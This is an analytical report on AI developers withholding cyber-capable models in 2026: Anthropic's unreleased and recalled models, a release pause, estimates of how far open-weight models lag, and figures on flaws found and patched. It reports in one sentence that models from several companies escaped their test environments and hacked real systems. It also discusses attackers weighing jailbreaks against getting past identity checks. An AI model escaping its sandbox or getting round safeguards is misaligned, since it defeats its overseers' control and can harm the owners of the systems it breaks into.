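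Attackers will generally choose the easier route. An attacker who can find a universal jailbreak for the public model in six hours has little reason to spend a year setting up a testing firm that could pass Anthropic's review. If finding a jailbreak takes months, a borrowed or fraudulently obtained Mythos account becomes much more attractive. Stronger filters on Fable 5 therefore give attackers more reason to try to get past the identity checks for Mythos 5.

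## Withholding a model from everyone

A provider that trusts neither its filters nor its identity checks can withhold a model from the public altogether. Anthropic did so three times in 2026, each time in a different way.

### Unreleased, recalled and delayed models

Anthropic never offered Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. About 50 partners were using the model, so this wasn't a complete withdrawal, but the effect was the same for everyone else. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

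In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, which had been public for three days. Such a recall, like closing an account, can't take back what the model has already produced. It can also break products that customers have built on the model.

In November, Anthropic kept its existing models on sale and held back newer ones. It had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models, Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The article conflates this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, until January. The release pause has no fixed end and lasts until Anthropic decides that the classifiers have improved. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier,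 Part 2* (2026) that AI developers have to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

A pause like this is the easiest form of withholding for customers because they keep the models they already have. Amodei calls the delays costly for Anthropic, but investors don't seem to have minded. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

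### Nobody to check

Withdrawal is the easiest rule to enforce against outside users because it removes their accounts. The provider doesn't need to identify anyone, resellers have no access to sell, and forged passports are useless. Of the five steps of enforcement, only revocation remains, and the provider does it once for everyone, which took Anthropic an evening.

The rule does much less to restrict people who already have internal access. Employees test unreleased models and use them in their work, so Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Outside evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Independent testing is especially useful before a release, but the people who got into Mythos Preview in April did so through a contractor that evaluated models. A withheld model can also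 cause harm without an intruder. Johnson notes that over the summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

Withholding a model doesn't protect it from theft, because the weights are still on the company's servers. It may even make theft more tempting, because the thief would gain the whole capability rather than only escaping the filters and monitoring on a model that anyone can rent.

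One company's restraint also doesn't bind its competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it tested OpenAI's models on a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking turned off, the two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards, in the same month Anthropic announced its pause.

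### What the June recall cost

We know who lost access in June and for how long, but not how much the loss harmed them. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that every customer worldwide went 19 days without the models, including European and Asian companies that had no recourse. The American defenders on the Commerce Department's list waited two weeks for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and agencies on that list. Foreign defenders waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access when the order ended.

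Two facts probably limited the damage. First, the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, and Glasswing members who still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. Second, both recalled models were only three days old. Legion LegalTech claimed that Fable 5 was "integral" to its platform, which is hard to take literally after three days, although the company may have switched from an older Claude model immediately. Recalling a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would do far more harm.

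There is no public estimate of the customers' losses, or of how many software flaws defenders would have found in those 19 days.

Much of what commentators said about the recall was prediction. One founder quoted by McCann advised companies to write a second model into their contracts, since a government could make any frontier model "go dark". The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that customers left. Bove thought the risk of another shutdown could complicate Anthropic's plans to list its shares. Governments abroad also had reason to worry, because the order made no exception for allied countries. They might conclude that they should rely on models they can run on their own servers, which Washington can't switch off.

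### How long the head start lasts

Withholding a dangerous model helps only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The best way to estimate how long that will take is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back or prevent its safeguards from being removed.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the October measurement by the research group Epoch AI, which combines several hacking tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

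In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability instead. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first public closed model to have matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

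| Measured by | What | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking on three simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's weights |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, or 64 when its weights came out |

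The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills, and a developer can catch up in general ability without catching up equally in hacking. The estimates also cover different models, since Epoch published its figure before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Even for a single model, the lag changes with the date. Kimi's grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

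Raschka also counts only models that the public could use, and he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the head start that withholding gives defenders, which begins when they get the withheld model. Epoch included Mythos Preview, which scored 165 and still led every open-weight model six months after its announcement.

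Kimi probably ended that lead. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, then an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by 4 November, about seven months after the announcement. That is near the short end of Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

Identity-based tiers also work only until open-weight models catch up, however well a provider checks its users. Anthropic requires a security-testing firm to have been registered for a year, and by the time a new firm qualifies, open-weight models may have passed the model it wanted. But each new closed model is ahead of open-weight models for a time, so a provider that always restricts its newest model can keep approved defenders several months ahead.

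### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Those months are useful only if defenders repair software during them. Such repairs are the best argument for withholding, and the evidence for them is strongest where companies fix their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many patches as usual.

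Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Anthropic uses its models to scan this software and reports the flaws to its maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
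| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Two days before Kimi's weights came out, about 4,460 reported flaws had no patch that Anthropic knew of. Not all of these are dangerous, and some aren't real. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside expert checking them, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Even so, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported when a comparable model became available to everyone.

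Human reviewers and maintainers are the bottleneck in fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws it had found. In May, some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

The harshest public assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, with just 15 added since September. Anthropic's own figure is 629, and the difference may be partly because the ledger hides the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports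 they published and confirmed six as minor flaws. These reports came through a service that leaves checking to the maintainers, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's claim that experts confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. They do show how much work a report can create for maintainers.

VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is too harsh, because nobody had reviewed most of those findings. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, raises a more basic objection. The public figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes could be the programme's main achievement, but outsiders can't check them.

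Only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic have led to known attacks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what an attacker could do before then. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before they ship the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model weaker than Mythos Preview, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Users therefore also need to install patches during the head start.

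### Defenders without the tool

Withholding a model also denies it to every defender who isn't on the approved list. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, this loss could be large. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of known open-source patches in the November table. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code without relying on volunteers. A widely available model may therefore lead to more repairs than a more capable one restricted to a few users.

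In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos does little to stop attackers from finding flaws. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 partly supports him, because the two were much closer at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This is a reason to withhold exploit writing while letting everyone search for flaws, as Fable 5.1 largely does.

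A user who can't get a withheld model may also move to one with weaker safeguards. Someone who switches from Claude to a downloaded copy of Kimi is no longer subject to Anthropic's filters and monitoring, which helps an attacker but hardly matters for an honest programmer. It isn't clear how many people switched in June. The shutdown lasted only 19 days and left other Claude models running, so it would be a weak test of what a long withdrawal might do.

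Opponents of withholding still have to explain what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without strong filters. The approved partners would have found the same flaws, but attackers would have had the model too while those flaws were still open. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October, after defenders had had six months' warning, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures was already straining the people who respond to attacks. They probably would not have coped better in the spring, without that warning.

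Withholding a model seems most justified when it lasts only a few months, the model is much better at attacking than public ones, and as many defenders as possible get early access. The case weakens as other companies catch up. Amodei therefore wants the law to set the pace for the whole industry, and Johnson reports that Amodei favours blocking the training and release of new models until they have matching safeguards. An American law could bind OpenAI and Google, but it couldn't stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of its next Kimi model in China. Amodei's plan also calls for coordination with China on AI safety.
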